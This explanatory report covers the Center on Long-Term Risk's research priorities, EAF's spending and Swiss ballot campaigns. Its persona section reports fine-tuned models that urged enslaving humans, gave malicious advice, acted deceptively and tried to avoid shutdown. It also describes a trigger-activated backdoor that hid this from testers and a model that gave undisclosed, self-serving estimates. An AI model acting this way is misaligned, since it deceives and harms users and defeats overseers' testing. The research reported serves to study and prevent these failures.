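DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found that, under certain conditions, each player would choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. Losing the whole prize this way is still far better than losing it in a ruinous war. Each player offers its opponent a fallback that is no better for the opponent than surrendering completely, so the opponent gains nothing by making tougher demands to reach it.

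The argument assumes that the players commit independently, that they don't expect anyone outside the scheme to bargain harder against those who join, and that they can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. These conditions are fairly strict, although according to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests that the argument may survive without the first. One of the paper's algorithms also needs repair, because it offers the fallback too freely and so invites exploitation. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plainer account of the work, adds the concern that AI systems able to read each other's code might also find aggressive commitments more attractive.

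### Taking the idea to AI companies

In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk began drafting policies that would make advanced AI systems more likely to use SPIs. It planned to turn these policies into practical requests to AI companies in 2026.

If SPIs benefit all sides, AI systems clever enough to cause a catastrophe should be clever enough to discover them without being asked. DiGiovanni agrees that they will probably use SPIs by default. This is a large concession, since it means that CLR's work matters only in the remaining cases. The worry is that developers or early AI systems could accidentally rule out their use.

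For example, a company might sensibly forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. But if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult a human, and thinks the added risk would be minimal. A safety team might still hesitate, because they don't fully trust the AI's judgement about its own values, which is why the rule exists.

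The plan is to make requests that take little effort to meet. CLR wants to write an explanation for technical staff who may know nothing about this kind of game theory, along with a checklist of ways to lose the option of using SPIs. Another suggestion is to include good material about SPIs in the data used to train AI models. CLR is also designing tests to find models that recommend irrevocable commitments without considering safer alternatives. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of cases, and doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

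Other researchers have started to build surrogate goals into existing systems. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) is about agents that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The aim is to make an agent respond to a threat against its surrogate goal as it would to an ordinary threat. Usefully, this approach doesn't require anyone to work out how strong the agent's bargaining position is. Theoretical work also continued with *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) and *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (November 2026).

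Some of the remaining work may have a deadline. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If so, spending more money later could not make up for a late start. But CLR plans to leave some of the less urgent questions to AI research assistants, and is developing tests of which tasks it can safely give them. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported that AI models were mostly poor at reasoning about the concepts, even with plenty of background material, though they already helped with some tasks and might soon help with many more.

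## Did the new priorities last, and did other groups share them?

CLR kept working on AI conflict, but from 2025 this was no longer its only top priority. In December 2026, one of CLR's two main research subjects was still safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to bargaining that leave every party at least as well off. The other, newer subject was traits such as spite and sadism, which could lead an AI to hurt others even outside a conflict. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), founded in 2020 by people from the same circle, never made AI conflict its main subject.

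CLR's stated priorities changed gradually:

| Year | Main research subjects | Events that affected the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Conflict and cooperation between AI systems, then malevolence | Illness stalled the work on malevolence |
| 2022 | AI conflict, evidential cooperation in large worlds, broad strategy | A funding shortfall late in the year |
| 2023 | Commitment races, SPIs and surrogate goals, spiteful dispositions | Three staff left and two joined |
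| 2024 | Advice for people who oversee AI, tests of conflict-prone traits | More staff left |
| 2025 | Model personas, SPIs, strategic readiness | The leadership changed twice |
| 2026 | Model personas, SPIs, strategic readiness | Malice outside conflict became an explicit concern |

### Conflict first, malice second

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) made conflict and cooperation its first priority for 2021 and "malevolence" its second. Its interest in malevolence grew out of an early 2020 essay by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann on the part that dictators with narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits played in some of history's worst catastrophes. CLR was unsure how malevolence compared with its existing work, and planned to find out. It also wanted to study how an AI system might come to prefer creating suffering.

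The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* reports that the organization made less progress on malevolence than it had hoped because a key staff member was ill for most of the year. Malevolence then disappeared from the list of main programmes. In a team of about fourteen, one person's illness could change what the organization worked on, so a subject's disappearance from a yearly plan doesn't show that anyone had decided it was unimportant.

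The work on conflict went better. Staff built game-theoretic models that let them compare different conflicts more rigorously. They also began to study rough influence over an AI's values as a separate subject. Developers who can't give an AI exactly the values they want might still influence its values enough that it bargains cooperatively.

In the same review, however, CLR admitted that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were still "either indirect", such as doing more research, or "non-robust", meaning that it wanted more research before anyone carried them out. The first parts of its conflict agenda had appeared two years earlier.

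Outsiders had little chance to judge the progress. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had no systematic evaluation of its research and called this "not ideal". It also kept much of the research private because, it explained in a note to the review, drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. There are sensible reasons for that caution, since describing an effective threat might help someone make one. But it leaves donors relying mostly on senior staff's views of their own work.

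CLR's priorities also depended on who worked there. By early 2022, it had three research leads, who set their own agendas. Jesse Clifton led a team studying the causes of conflict. Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo mostly worked separately on cooperation with agents too far away to contact.

### Eighteen million dollars for cooperative AI

The clearest sign that the cooperation agenda had spread beyond CLR was the funding it received in 2021. That year, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new nonprofit that CLR's staff advised, committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation, which three CLR staff helped set up. CERR also gave Carnegie Mellon University $3 million for a laboratory under Vincent Conitzer, the computer scientist who had developed the theory of SPIs with Caspar Oesterheld. Together, these sums were about ten times CLR's budget for that year.

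CERR acted partly on CLR's advice, and it gave CLR itself about $1.24 million in the same year. CLR was "ambivalent" about its performance as an adviser. It was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but it had failed to investigate causes systematically and had usually looked at opportunities it heard about through people it already knew. The Cooperative AI Foundation later helped fund CLR's research on spite. The field's growth is therefore weak evidence about whether an independent funder, starting from scratch, would have chosen the same priority.

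The researchers who joined are slightly better evidence. Academics such as Conitzer have other problems to work on, and people can want AI systems to cooperate without having a special interest in s-risks. The subject CLR had chosen won support from some people with different values.

There was less interest in whether capable AI systems that do what their developers want would avoid ruinous wars without anyone's help, the question that mattered most to CLR's case. If they would, CLR's work on conflict would add nothing to ordinary safety research. Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a 2022 series of posts that capable AIs might still end up in conflicts they would rather avoid, and that some might not mind a conflict that people would find terrible. The series "didn't get much engagement", according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022),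 though outside researchers had liked some of the drafts.

### Cooperating with strangers across the universe

In 2022, CLR named three research programmes and put most of its effort into one of them, AI conflict. The other two were broad strategy for reducing s-risks and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that people can gain by cooperating with similar agents in parts of the universe they will never reach.

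ECL extends the puzzle of the 20 letters, in which people who reason alike all do better if they all cooperate. Suppose Ann wants to reduce suffering, and a distant stranger who makes decisions much as she does wants to create beauty. Ann can do 10 units of good by her own values, or 7 by her own and 6 by the stranger's. The stranger has the same choice in reverse. If both pursue only their own aims, each gets 10 units, but if both compromise, each gets 7 + 6 = 13.

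Ann can't cause the stranger to do anything. But if they think alike, her decision to compromise is evidence that the stranger has compromised too. This is the same reason for cooperating as in the letter puzzle. In a large enough universe, there could be a great many such strangers, and Ann might then have to aim at a weighted mixture of all their values instead of her own.

CLR cared about ECL because, if the argument works, it matters much more that AI systems can cooperate with agents whose values differ from theirs, even if developers have solved the problem of controlling those systems. ECL therefore gave CLR a second reason to study cooperation, one that does not depend on how likely wars between AI systems are.

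By 2024, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page gave a reason to doubt that ECL should guide the actions of people or early AI systems. An agent's decisions may be much more closely linked to the decisions of agents who share its values than to those of agents who don't. Suppose Ann gives up 3 units by compromising with a stranger whose values differ from hers, and gains 6 if the stranger compromises too. To break even, her compromise has to make the stranger's at least 50 percentage points more likely. If it makes the stranger's only 20 points more likely, she gives up 3 units for an expected gain of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

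Kokotajlo left for OpenAI in early 2022, and by 2025 ECL was no longer one of CLR's main programmes. Some of the thinking behind ECL survived in advice on preventing AI systems from making serious mistakes when they reason about agents they can't contact.

### A shortage of money, and a turn to experiments

Late in 2022, CLR ran short of money after what it called "recent events". It cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts so that the money would last six months. The shortage slowed its work recruiting and advising people interested in s-risks, because it couldn't immediately replace staff who had left.

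CLR kept its research subjects after the cuts. In 2023, Clifton became its sole executive director, replacing the group of lead researchers who had been running it. In a review of that year, Clifton reported work on commitment races, SPIs and ways to give AI systems surrogate goals. CLR also studied "conflict-prone dispositions" such as spite, so part of the interest in malice had returned, though only as a cause of conflict. Clifton admitted that CLR had "accumulated a lot of research debt", meaning that it had worked out more than it had written up. Its priority for 2024 was to draft a manual for people who oversee advanced AI, with advice on avoiding disastrous bargaining policies.

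Meanwhile, CLR had begun testing language models. In 2022, it started building a dataset to measure how well they cooperate. The next year, it worked with outside researchers on Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy designed to be better for studying cooperation. Clifton doubted that such tests could reveal much about the far more powerful systems CLR worried about, but wanted staff to have practice before those systems arrived.

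In 2025, experiments became most of CLR's research. Taylor and Cook (2025), in *2025 Plans*, explained that many promising measures against s-risks would have to go through AI companies, government institutes and the wider field of AI safety. CLR therefore wanted to be known by the end of the year as a leader in one relevant area of research. They considered three subjects:

- how models develop different characters, or "personas"
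- how models behave in long interactions with one another
- how AI assistants could help with research on strategy

CLR chose the first subject, malice, although the second was the natural continuation of the work on conflict. Taylor and Cook had said they would decide by how tractable each subject was, how well it suited the team, and what chances it offered to work with others. Those are good reasons for a small group to pick a project, but they don't require judging malice to be a bigger danger than conflict.

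The leadership was changing at the same time. Clifton, who had written the 2020 agenda, stepped down in January 2025. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over as managing director and research director, but Taylor left in August. Niels Warncke took charge of the experiments, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). A new leader with different skills might have moved CLR towards experiments even if nobody had changed their mind about conflict.

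The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did explain one change in its reasoning. Its 2024 experimental agenda dealt with suffering that AI systems create deliberately during conflicts. In CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, Warncke broadened this to include AI systems that want to create suffering for other reasons. He wrote that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely", so CLR preferred research that could be useful in many scenarios. The 2020 agenda had relied on the stronger judgement that threats and conflict were among the most important sources of future suffering.

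### How narrow training can make a model malicious

In the experiments that attracted most attention, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned finished language models, which means they trained them further on a smaller set of examples. In these examples, a user asked for code, and the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention the flaws. None of the examples concerned politics, violence or the future of humanity.

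When the researchers then asked about other subjects, some of the models claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They later reported in *Nature* that as many as 50% of responses were misaligned in some cases. The models were inconsistent, though, and sometimes behaved well.

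In a control experiment, the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model malicious, so flawed code by itself was not enough to cause the effect. It seems to have mattered that, in the original examples, the assistant was quietly harming the person it was supposed to help.

The team also trained models to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger. These models became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a safety tester who didn't know about it would have found nothing wrong.

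Researchers at CLR explain such results with the idea of a persona, a set of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learned from. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software may well hold other unpleasant attitudes. If training rewards a model for the sabotage, the model may also take on other traits of that persona that nobody trained.

Two follow-ups used milder material. Taylor and colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The tasks were harmless, such as writing poems and simple functions. After training on them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. Reward hacking also happens by accident in ordinary training, so this experiment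 is closer to real practice than the one with insecure code.

In the other follow-up, GPT-4.1 was trained on examples that contained no bad behaviour, only a liking for unpopular music, architecture and the like. It then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original study. Further tests suggested that this happened because the tastes were unpopular. A developer therefore can't prevent the problem just by removing every harmful example from the training data.

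### Asking for the bad trait

CLR's researchers also led work on a remedy called "inoculation prompting". In the training examples, developers instruct the model to show a trait they don't want. They leave that instruction out when they use the model.

In the simplest demonstration, researchers trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. They wanted it to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English, in capitals. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

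The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When a model is instructed to write insecure code during training, learning to do so puts less pressure on it to become an assistant that sabotages its users. This would also explain the result with the security class, where the user's request served as the instruction. Anthropic found that inoculation prompting could prevent the wider misalignment that comes from reward hacking.

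In 2026, CLR's researchers investigated the remedy's weaknesses. Instructions similar to the one used in training can still bring out the unwanted trait, and a wanted trait may weaken when the instruction is absent. One improved version mixes in examples known to be safe, paired with varied ordinary instructions. It worked even when only 5% of the examples were known to be safe, provided the developers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. Another version replaces the instruction with a removable add-on to the model. Across nine experimental setups, this version generally offered a better balance between keeping good traits and suppressing bad ones, but the size of the improvement was uncertain.

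### An old fear in a form people can test

In FRI's first years, Gloor imagined fundamentalists who built an AI to punish sinners, and Sotala and Gloor wrote about crowds who enjoyed watching people die. Nobody could run experiments on suffering on a galactic scale, but CLR's researchers can now train a model in two ways, ask both versions the same questions and count the malicious answers.

In the new experiments, however, the malice appears in the AI itself, and the people training the AI may not have wanted it to be malicious. Most of FRI's early examples involved cruel people who used AI as a tool. The experiments are closer to the early fear of near misses, such as the AI that set out to minimize human values because one sign was reversed.

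In *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025), Warncke, Riché and Tan argued that safety researchers should care about how an AI goes wrong as well as whether it does. An AI indifferent to people might kill them all, but a sadistic one might keep them alive to suffer, which could be much worse. If developers can't be sure of making an AI good, they should at least try to prevent it from being cruel. Gloor made almost the same argument in 2016 for measures that would make failure less terrible.

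A chatbot's remarks about enslaving humans are weak evidence that an AI would have a lasting wish to cause suffering. The fine-tuned models behaved inconsistently and mostly produced alarming text, and an AI could want power over people without wanting them to be in pain. Warncke and colleagues admitted that their approach was "a bit of a bet" that the first very powerful systems would resemble current ones. Heavy training on difficult tasks might push all capable AI systems towards the same strategies, whatever character they started with. Very advanced systems might also have characters that don't fit human categories.

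One reader of the essay pointed out that the training text contains an enormous number of possible personas, so researchers need a way to tell which ones affect a model's behaviour. Another thought newer models had shifted from playing arbitrary characters towards having a central character of their own, because developers now train them so heavily on tasks where the models see the results of their actions. Warncke and colleagues had a fair answer to the general doubt, which was that they didn't know of anything else they could test today that was much more likely to apply to future systems.

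The Center on Long-Term Risk's study of spite is more closely tied to s-risks. The center reported that it was investigating whether training on constant-sum games makes an AI spiteful. In these games, the players' scores always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only if the other loses. The center hadn't published the results by the end of 2025.

This might go wrong if, for example, developers train AIs only on chess. They couldn't tell an AI that wants a high score for itself from one that wants its opponent to have a low score, because both should play the same moves and get the same reward. The two would behave differently in a game where the AI chooses between 5 points for each player and 4 points for itself with nothing for the other player. The first AI would take the 5 points, while the spiteful one would give up a point to make sure the other player got nothing.

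CLR hasn't published its results, so others can't yet use them to tell whether real models learn spite in this way. But the experiment connects CLR's old and new subjects, because a spiteful AI would be dangerous to negotiate with and might also cause suffering outside negotiations.

Some of CLR's other recent research is only loosely connected to s-risks. In a 2026 paper on "value leakage", Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models to tell a user who was considering investing in an AI company how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and usually didn't tell the user that the choice of company had affected its estimate. This finding might interest any AI safety group, and the paper is an example of the closer ties CLR had wanted with the rest of the field. A suffering-focused donor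 might reasonably ask how much of this work other groups would have done anyway.

In August 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still counted cooperation among its main concerns, describing its work as research on harmful tendencies in AI systems and on failures of cooperation between them. By early December, its list of publications included DiGiovanni's plans for 2027 research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), but no review of the whole organization's year. DiGiovanni expected to spend significant time on those plans, but added that he "wouldn't be surprised if we change our priorities".

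### Deciding when to act

Since 2025, CLR has also had a research programme on the danger of acting too early. In this programme, which it calls "strategic readiness", CLR studies when and how it could intervene against s-risks and be reasonably confident of helping. The idea follows from CLR's admission in 2021 that its best direct interventions weren't robust. That year, some staff began reading about decisions under deep uncertainty after long discussions of how attempts to improve the far future could backfire.

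A measure can go wrong in at least two ways. Suppose CLR persuades an AI company to train its models on material about SPIs. The training might fail, either because the models learn to talk about SPIs but bargain as before, or because they misunderstand the idea and become more willing to make threats. It could also work as planned and still do harm, for instance if AI systems that expect less destructive conflicts become more willing to start them. Evidence that the models had learned what CLR intended would rule out only the first problem.

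Taylor and Cook planned to approach this by imagining in detail how AI might develop in the near future and modelling what a measure would do under different conditions. For 2026, CLR wanted to identify the conditions in which its work on personas and SPIs would be safe to put into practice, and to decide which events would signal that it was time to do so. It hoped to hire one researcher for this programme.

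Unlike saving money, this answer to the timing problem lets CLR go on paying researchers and getting to know staff at AI companies while it holds back from asking those companies to change anything. If it had invested its money until a robust measure appeared, it might have had nobody able to recognize one. The programme therefore addresses the risk of doing something harmful too soon, but it doesn't show whether the research budget is the right size.

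A group that waits for strong evidence before acting could miss its chance. DiGiovanni has warned that surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes other commitments. CLR's plan to watch for signs of readiness is a sensible response, but most of the research is private, so outsiders can't check whether CLR's standard is too strict for any real measure to meet, or so loose that its favourite projects are bound to pass.

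Some of CLR's philosophical work raises a harder problem, the worry that people often can't tell, even roughly, which of their options will be best for the far future. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé, 2025) explores the idea that people should set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide by the rest. A donor who can't say whether a project will help or harm people in a thousand years, but knows that it will help some people this year, would then have a reason to support it.

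CLR's researchers concluded that this approach favours work on present problems over work on the distant future. This doesn't refute CLR's mission, because someone might reject the approach or think that some effects on s-risks are predictable enough to count. But it is unusual for an organization's own researchers to publish an argument that, if correct, would give many of its donors a reason to fund other work. If they are right, acting on s-risks later may not solve the problem, since waiting helps only if the effects eventually become clearer.

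### A different choice at CRS

CRS began just as CLR was concentrating on AI conflict. Soon afterwards, CRS co-founder Baumann answered questions about the organization on the EA Forum. His interests included moral questions, the governance of space, electoral reform, better political systems and ways to represent future generations in politics. He had also written about "risk factors", conditions that make s-risks more likely and that can be identified without predicting exactly how an s-risk would happen.

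Baumann and Vinding's main aim was to start a larger research project on reducing suffering. They planned to write some of the research themselves and persuade others to share their concern. Baumann said that if CRS succeeded beyond expectations, in ten years many more thoughtful people would give considerable weight to preventing suffering, and the research would have a place in universities or other social movements. This aim is much closer to the moral advocacy that EAF had given up than to CLR's work on bargaining.

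One reason was that he was coming to think the usual contrast between s-risks and threats to humanity's survival was misleading, because there are many other ways to improve the long-term future. He also preferred changes that steer the future in "robustly positive directions". He thought a good outcome would be a society with some moral concern for all sentient beings and reliable ways for people with different values to compromise. Meat grown from cells is a small example, since it could spare animals without requiring anyone to give up meat.

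Baumann was also less certain that the worst outcomes deserved nearly all the attention. He had written a document on whether to focus on them or on the suffering in more ordinary and more likely futures, but had reached no clear conclusion. CLR's mission, by contrast, is to address worst-case risks.

More broadly, it may be best to work on s-risks through a proxy, a more ordinary goal whose achievement should also make them less likely. Preventing s-risks is an abstract goal that is never finished, and someone who succeeds may have nothing to show for it. People usually work better towards goals they can measure and complete. They also find more allies for aims that others already share, such as stronger institutions or safeguards against sadistic leaders.

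A doctor can give a healthy patient useful advice without knowing which disease the patient will eventually get, because quitting smoking and exercising reduce the risk of many diseases. Similarly, a society with less hatred, better cooperation and fewer cruel leaders might be safer from s-risks that nobody has thought of. The effects of these dangers may also multiply. For example, if sadistic leaders and a breakdown in cooperation each tripled the risk, together they would make it nine times as high, and removing either would cut it by two-thirds.

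It is hard to choose a proxy that is closely enough connected to the real goal. EAF's ballots on canteen menus were a distant proxy, and so is electoral reform. Electoral reform may be worth having for many reasons, but thousands of other people already work on politics, and a group the size of CRS would need some luck to make a noticeable difference. A group that works towards a measurable proxy can also become attached to the measure and forget why it mattered.

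CRS had no formal way to measure its effect when Baumann answered these questions. One reader pointed out that even the success Baumann described would be hard to credit to CRS, because CLR or others could cause the same growth in concern for suffering. The reader rightly added that this problem was far from unique to CRS. CLR also had no systematic review of its own research.

Five years later, CRS had grown without changing its basic approach. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) told donors that it concentrated on suffering-focused ethics and on avoiding worst-case outcomes. Four people had joined its team of three. It was putting more effort into communicating its research and finding collaborators, and had started a newsletter. Vinding had finished a draft of *Compassionate Purpose*, a book combining ethics and self-help for people who want to reduce suffering. CRS was still tiny,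 with an expected budget of at least $200,000 for the next year.

The difference between CRS and CLR was partly a division of labour. Baumann recommended that donors support both groups and called their work "crucial research". He had written the essay on malevolent leaders with Althaus, who was then at CLR, and he joined CLR's board. Someone can value research on AI bargaining and still think that one more small organization would do more good by working on something else.

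But Baumann understood CLR's cooperation agenda as well as almost anyone. He had named surrogate goals and written two papers on them, yet he helped to found a group that worked mainly on values, institutions and broad risk factors. CLR had made a serious judgement about where its own researchers could do most good, but not every well-informed person with the same concerns shared its priorities. By 2025 CLR itself was giving most of its research time to a different subject.

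## How much was spent on work that was later dropped, and what did it leave behind?

Most of the money that EAF and its predecessors spent on their own projects in the early years went to work they later dropped, spun off or handed to others. The sums were small, and much of the work continued elsewhere. The accounts allow a rough estimate of the loss, but it depends on whether to count spending on projects that were never meant to prevent s-risks, such as a ballot on canteen menus.

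### The accounts

The figures below are in Swiss francs. Those for 2014 to 2016 come from the Effective Altruism Foundation's published finances, and those for 2018 come from its provisional budget.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 (income) | 2018 (budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising, mainly REG | 47,812 | 75,166 | 234,938 | 229,664 |
| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 112,431 | 256,877 | spun off |
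| Wild-animal research | – | – | – | 137,257 |
| Outreach and community | 110,894 | 131,413 | 380,170 | 268,571 |
| FRI | 29,204 | 72,261 | 566,579 | 318,188 |
| **Own programmes** | **300,434** | **391,271** | **1,438,564** | **953,679** |
| FRI's share of own programmes | 10% | 18% | 39% | 33% |
| Grants passed on | 494,935 | 728,067 | left out | left out |

The totals leave out donations that the groups passed on to other charities. In 2014, donors could name the charities they wanted to support, and the board followed every request, so the groups had little say in how that money was used.

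Some budget lines covered different things in different years. In 2014, outreach included furnishing an office, bookkeeping and general fundraising, which served every project. By 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had moved its tax-deduction service from outreach to fundraising. Wild-animal research belonged to Sentience Politics until June 2017. Excluding the separate budget for that research raises FRI's share for 2018 from 33% to 39%. FRI's share of the staff was at least as high, since EAF planned to give it 5 to 9 of the 14 to 19 full-time posts.

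The 2016 column shows what each project received, which can differ a lot from what it spent. The Foundational Research Institute's *Annual Financial Statement 2016* records expenses of CHF 245,154 and a surplus of CHF 315,703. The largest cost was salaries, at CHF 105,020, and travel and accommodation cost about CHF 55,700. FRI more than tripled its spending in a year and still saved over half of its income. By the end of 2017, it had CHF 417,281 in reserve, enough for 16 months.

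So FRI did save some of the money, as a critic who thinks it should have waited would want. But it held those savings as a reserve rather than an investment, and the statement records one franc of interest for all of 2016.

In the same year, EAF's board gave FRI half of the unrestricted donations, but donors who chose a project themselves gave FRI only 14% of their money (CHF 52,394 of CHF 372,375). They gave Sentience Politics and REG about CHF 135,000 each. For 2017, EAF expected to put most unrestricted gifts into outreach and FRI, and it advised anyone who wanted to support Sentience Politics to earmark their donation. If EAF had run only s-risk research, it would probably have lost some of the gifts earmarked for other projects instead of being able to save them for FRI.

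### Estimating the lost share

Call the spending on each line of work sᵢ, and the share of its value that lasted rᵢ. If everything lasted, rᵢ is 1, and if nothing did, it is 0. The lost share of the money is then

Σsᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / Σsᵢ.

The year 2015 is a good example because its spending figures are complete. If FRI's work kept all its value and everything else left nothing, the loss would be 75,166 + 112,431 + 131,413 = CHF 319,010 of the CHF 391,271 spent, or 82%. If the other work kept half its value, the loss would be 41%. If only the outreach was lost, the loss would be CHF 131,413, or 34%.

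The same assumptions give these results for the other years:

| Assumption | 2014 | 2015 | 2018 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside FRI lasted | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| Half of the work outside FRI lasted | 45% | 41% | 33% |
| Only outreach was lost | 37% | 34% | 28% |

All three assumptions are open to dispute. Several projects outside FRI still exist in some form, so it is too harsh to say that nothing outside FRI lasted. Saying so also judges REG by a goal it never had.

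The assumption that half the value lasted is a guess, because nobody measured it. A figure of 30% or 70% would be as easy to defend.

Counting only the outreach as lost is less generous to EAF than it looks. It excuses REG and Sentience Politics because they had their own aims, but it writes off the spending with the strongest case for having helped with s-risks, since recruits could change subjects when the organization did. Anyone who excuses those two projects should arguably leave them out of the total as well. That leaves FRI and outreach, which together cost CHF 203,674 in 2015, and 65% of that would be lost if all the outreach were.

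All these estimates also overstate how much of FRI's work was preserved, because they count all of it. FRI had changed one of its main questions by 2016 and dropped ethics from its research plans by late 2018. If half the value of its 2015 work was also lost, the 82% rises to 91%.

Including the grants would instead lower the figure. If they all kept their value, the worst case for 2015 would fall from 82% to 29%, because the CHF 319,010 would be divided by a total of CHF 1,119,338. Both percentages are correct, so EAF's critics could cite the first and its defenders the second.

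More fundamentally, the formula counts francs without measuring how much good each one did. It gives the same weight to a franc that raised thirty more for charity and a franc that printed a leaflet. It also assumes the work was at worst useless. Tomasik feared some outreach might increase suffering, in which case r would be negative and the lost share could exceed 100%.

### What the ballots achieved

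The Zurich aid initiative shows how hard it is to judge r when an organization is changing course. In November 2019, 69.7% of voters approved a milder version of EAF's proposal. The approved version was to raise the city's spending on development aid from around $3 million to around $8 million a year, with grants based on research into effectiveness and cost-effectiveness.

EAF's original text would have raised the budget to about $87 million. EAF later estimated that this version had less than a 1% chance of passing, and planned to withdraw it before the vote to avoid bad publicity. Swiss cities often respond to an initiative with a counterproposal, and the first draft of Zurich's had nothing about effectiveness. In June 2018, Jonas Vollmer spoke to the council's finance committee and persuaded it to include effectiveness in return for a promise to withdraw the original. The council backed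 the new text by 79 votes to 38.

EAF estimated that the campaign cost about $25,000 in cash and $190,000 in senior staff time, and that it raised aid money with a present value of $20–160 million. The range is wide mainly because it depends on how much someone discounts payments over the next 50 years. EAF also allowed for the city's grants probably doing less good than the best charities. It estimated that each dollar it spent did as much good as donating between $1.40 and $50 to GiveWell's top charities.

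This campaign succeeded because EAF finished it, though it would have counted as a loss at the end of 2017, when EAF was already moving towards s-risks and the initiative as written had almost no chance. Some of its value may still have been wasted because EAF had changed focus. EAF had the contacts to help the city apply the new rule on effectiveness, but little time to use them.

For anyone who cares only about s-risks, the Zurich vote achieved very little, though a few people may have learned from it how to negotiate with politicians.

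The animal ballots had mixed results. In November 2017, 60% of Zurich's voters supported promoting environmentally friendly food, which the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) called Sentience Politics' first major success at the polls. But the counterproposals that came out of these food initiatives omitted the original wording about plant-based and animal-friendly meals, and EAF never had time to find out whether they changed what people ate. In Basel, 74.7% of voters rejected fundamental rights for primates.

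The largest campaign came to a vote in September 2022, five years after Sentience Politics left EAF. The initiative would have abolished factory farming in Switzerland within 25 years and given cows, pigs and chickens more space and regular outdoor access. Reuters' *Swiss reject initiative to ban factory farming* (2022) reported a provisional count of 62.86% against.

The campaigners found some comfort in the result. Sentience's *We lost the vote, and factory farmed animals still need our help* cites more than a million supporters, a 55.2% majority in the canton of Basel-Stadt, and over 1,000 media articles that year. Support was 43% among voters under 30 and 27% among those aged 70 or over. A later vote could go differently if people keep their views as they age, but it may not if they become more conservative about farming.

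Naoki Peter, co-president of Sentience Politics, published a more critical account by Philipp Ryf, who had helped lead the campaign. Ryf thought the proposal might have contained too many demands and that the group should have looked for allies sooner. It had launched the initiative alone, against opponents with far more money, and for most of the campaign it lacked farmers whom the public would trust to speak for it. The campaign was an expensive way to learn this, but the lessons are of some use to a group that plans to run more ballots.

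### The organizations that carried on

Sentience Politics, now called Sentience, plans to run more ballot initiatives. In 2026, it was preparing one on outdoor access for farm animals and pressing Swiss supermarkets to improve conditions for chickens. EAF's early spending helped build an organization that was still active nine years after separating from EAF, though later donors and staff deserve much of the credit for what it has done since 2017.

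The Sentience Institute, which started with a $60,000 grant from EAF, ended up working closer to s-risks than its first projects suggested. In 2017, it surveyed American attitudes to factory farming and studied what animal advocates could learn from the British campaign against slavery. Research on farmed animals then grew quickly elsewhere, while hardly anyone was studying artificial minds that might have feelings, so the institute moved into that field. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, described its main subject as digital minds, meaning computer systems that seem to reason, feel or act on their own.

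This doesn't quite fill the gap FRI left in consciousness research, because much of the institute's work is about what people believe about AI minds and how they treat them. But a society that dismisses the possibility of digital suffering is more likely to cause it, so a grant from the animal programme ended up supporting work that an s-risk donor might well have chosen. Nobody planned this in 2017, so it owes more to good luck and capable staff than to EAF's foresight.

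Wild-animal research also continued in a new organization. The project published five papers in its first six months but had only one month's reserves at the end of 2017. The EA Animal Welfare Fund, which pools donations for animal charities, gave it $30,000 in April 2017, $50,000 in November and $100,000 in March 2018. In 2019, the project merged with Utility Farm to become Wild Animal Initiative, which tries to establish wild animal welfare as a field of biology.

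After mid-2017 this project had its own earmarked money, so it took almost nothing from FRI except some attention from the managers and support staff. It is therefore unfair to include its CHF 137,257 for 2018 in the table's 67% as money diverted from s-risk research. Its donors wanted to help wild animals, and the project outlasted EAF.

### Money for other charities

REG looks best when judged by its own aim, which was to raise more for other charities than it cost. In 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation recorded $9,968,506 in donations through REG and its tax-deduction service, and estimated that donors would not otherwise have given $5,545,783 of that. The two services cost about $171,000 to run, so by that estimate each dollar spent brought in about $32 in extra donations for other charities.

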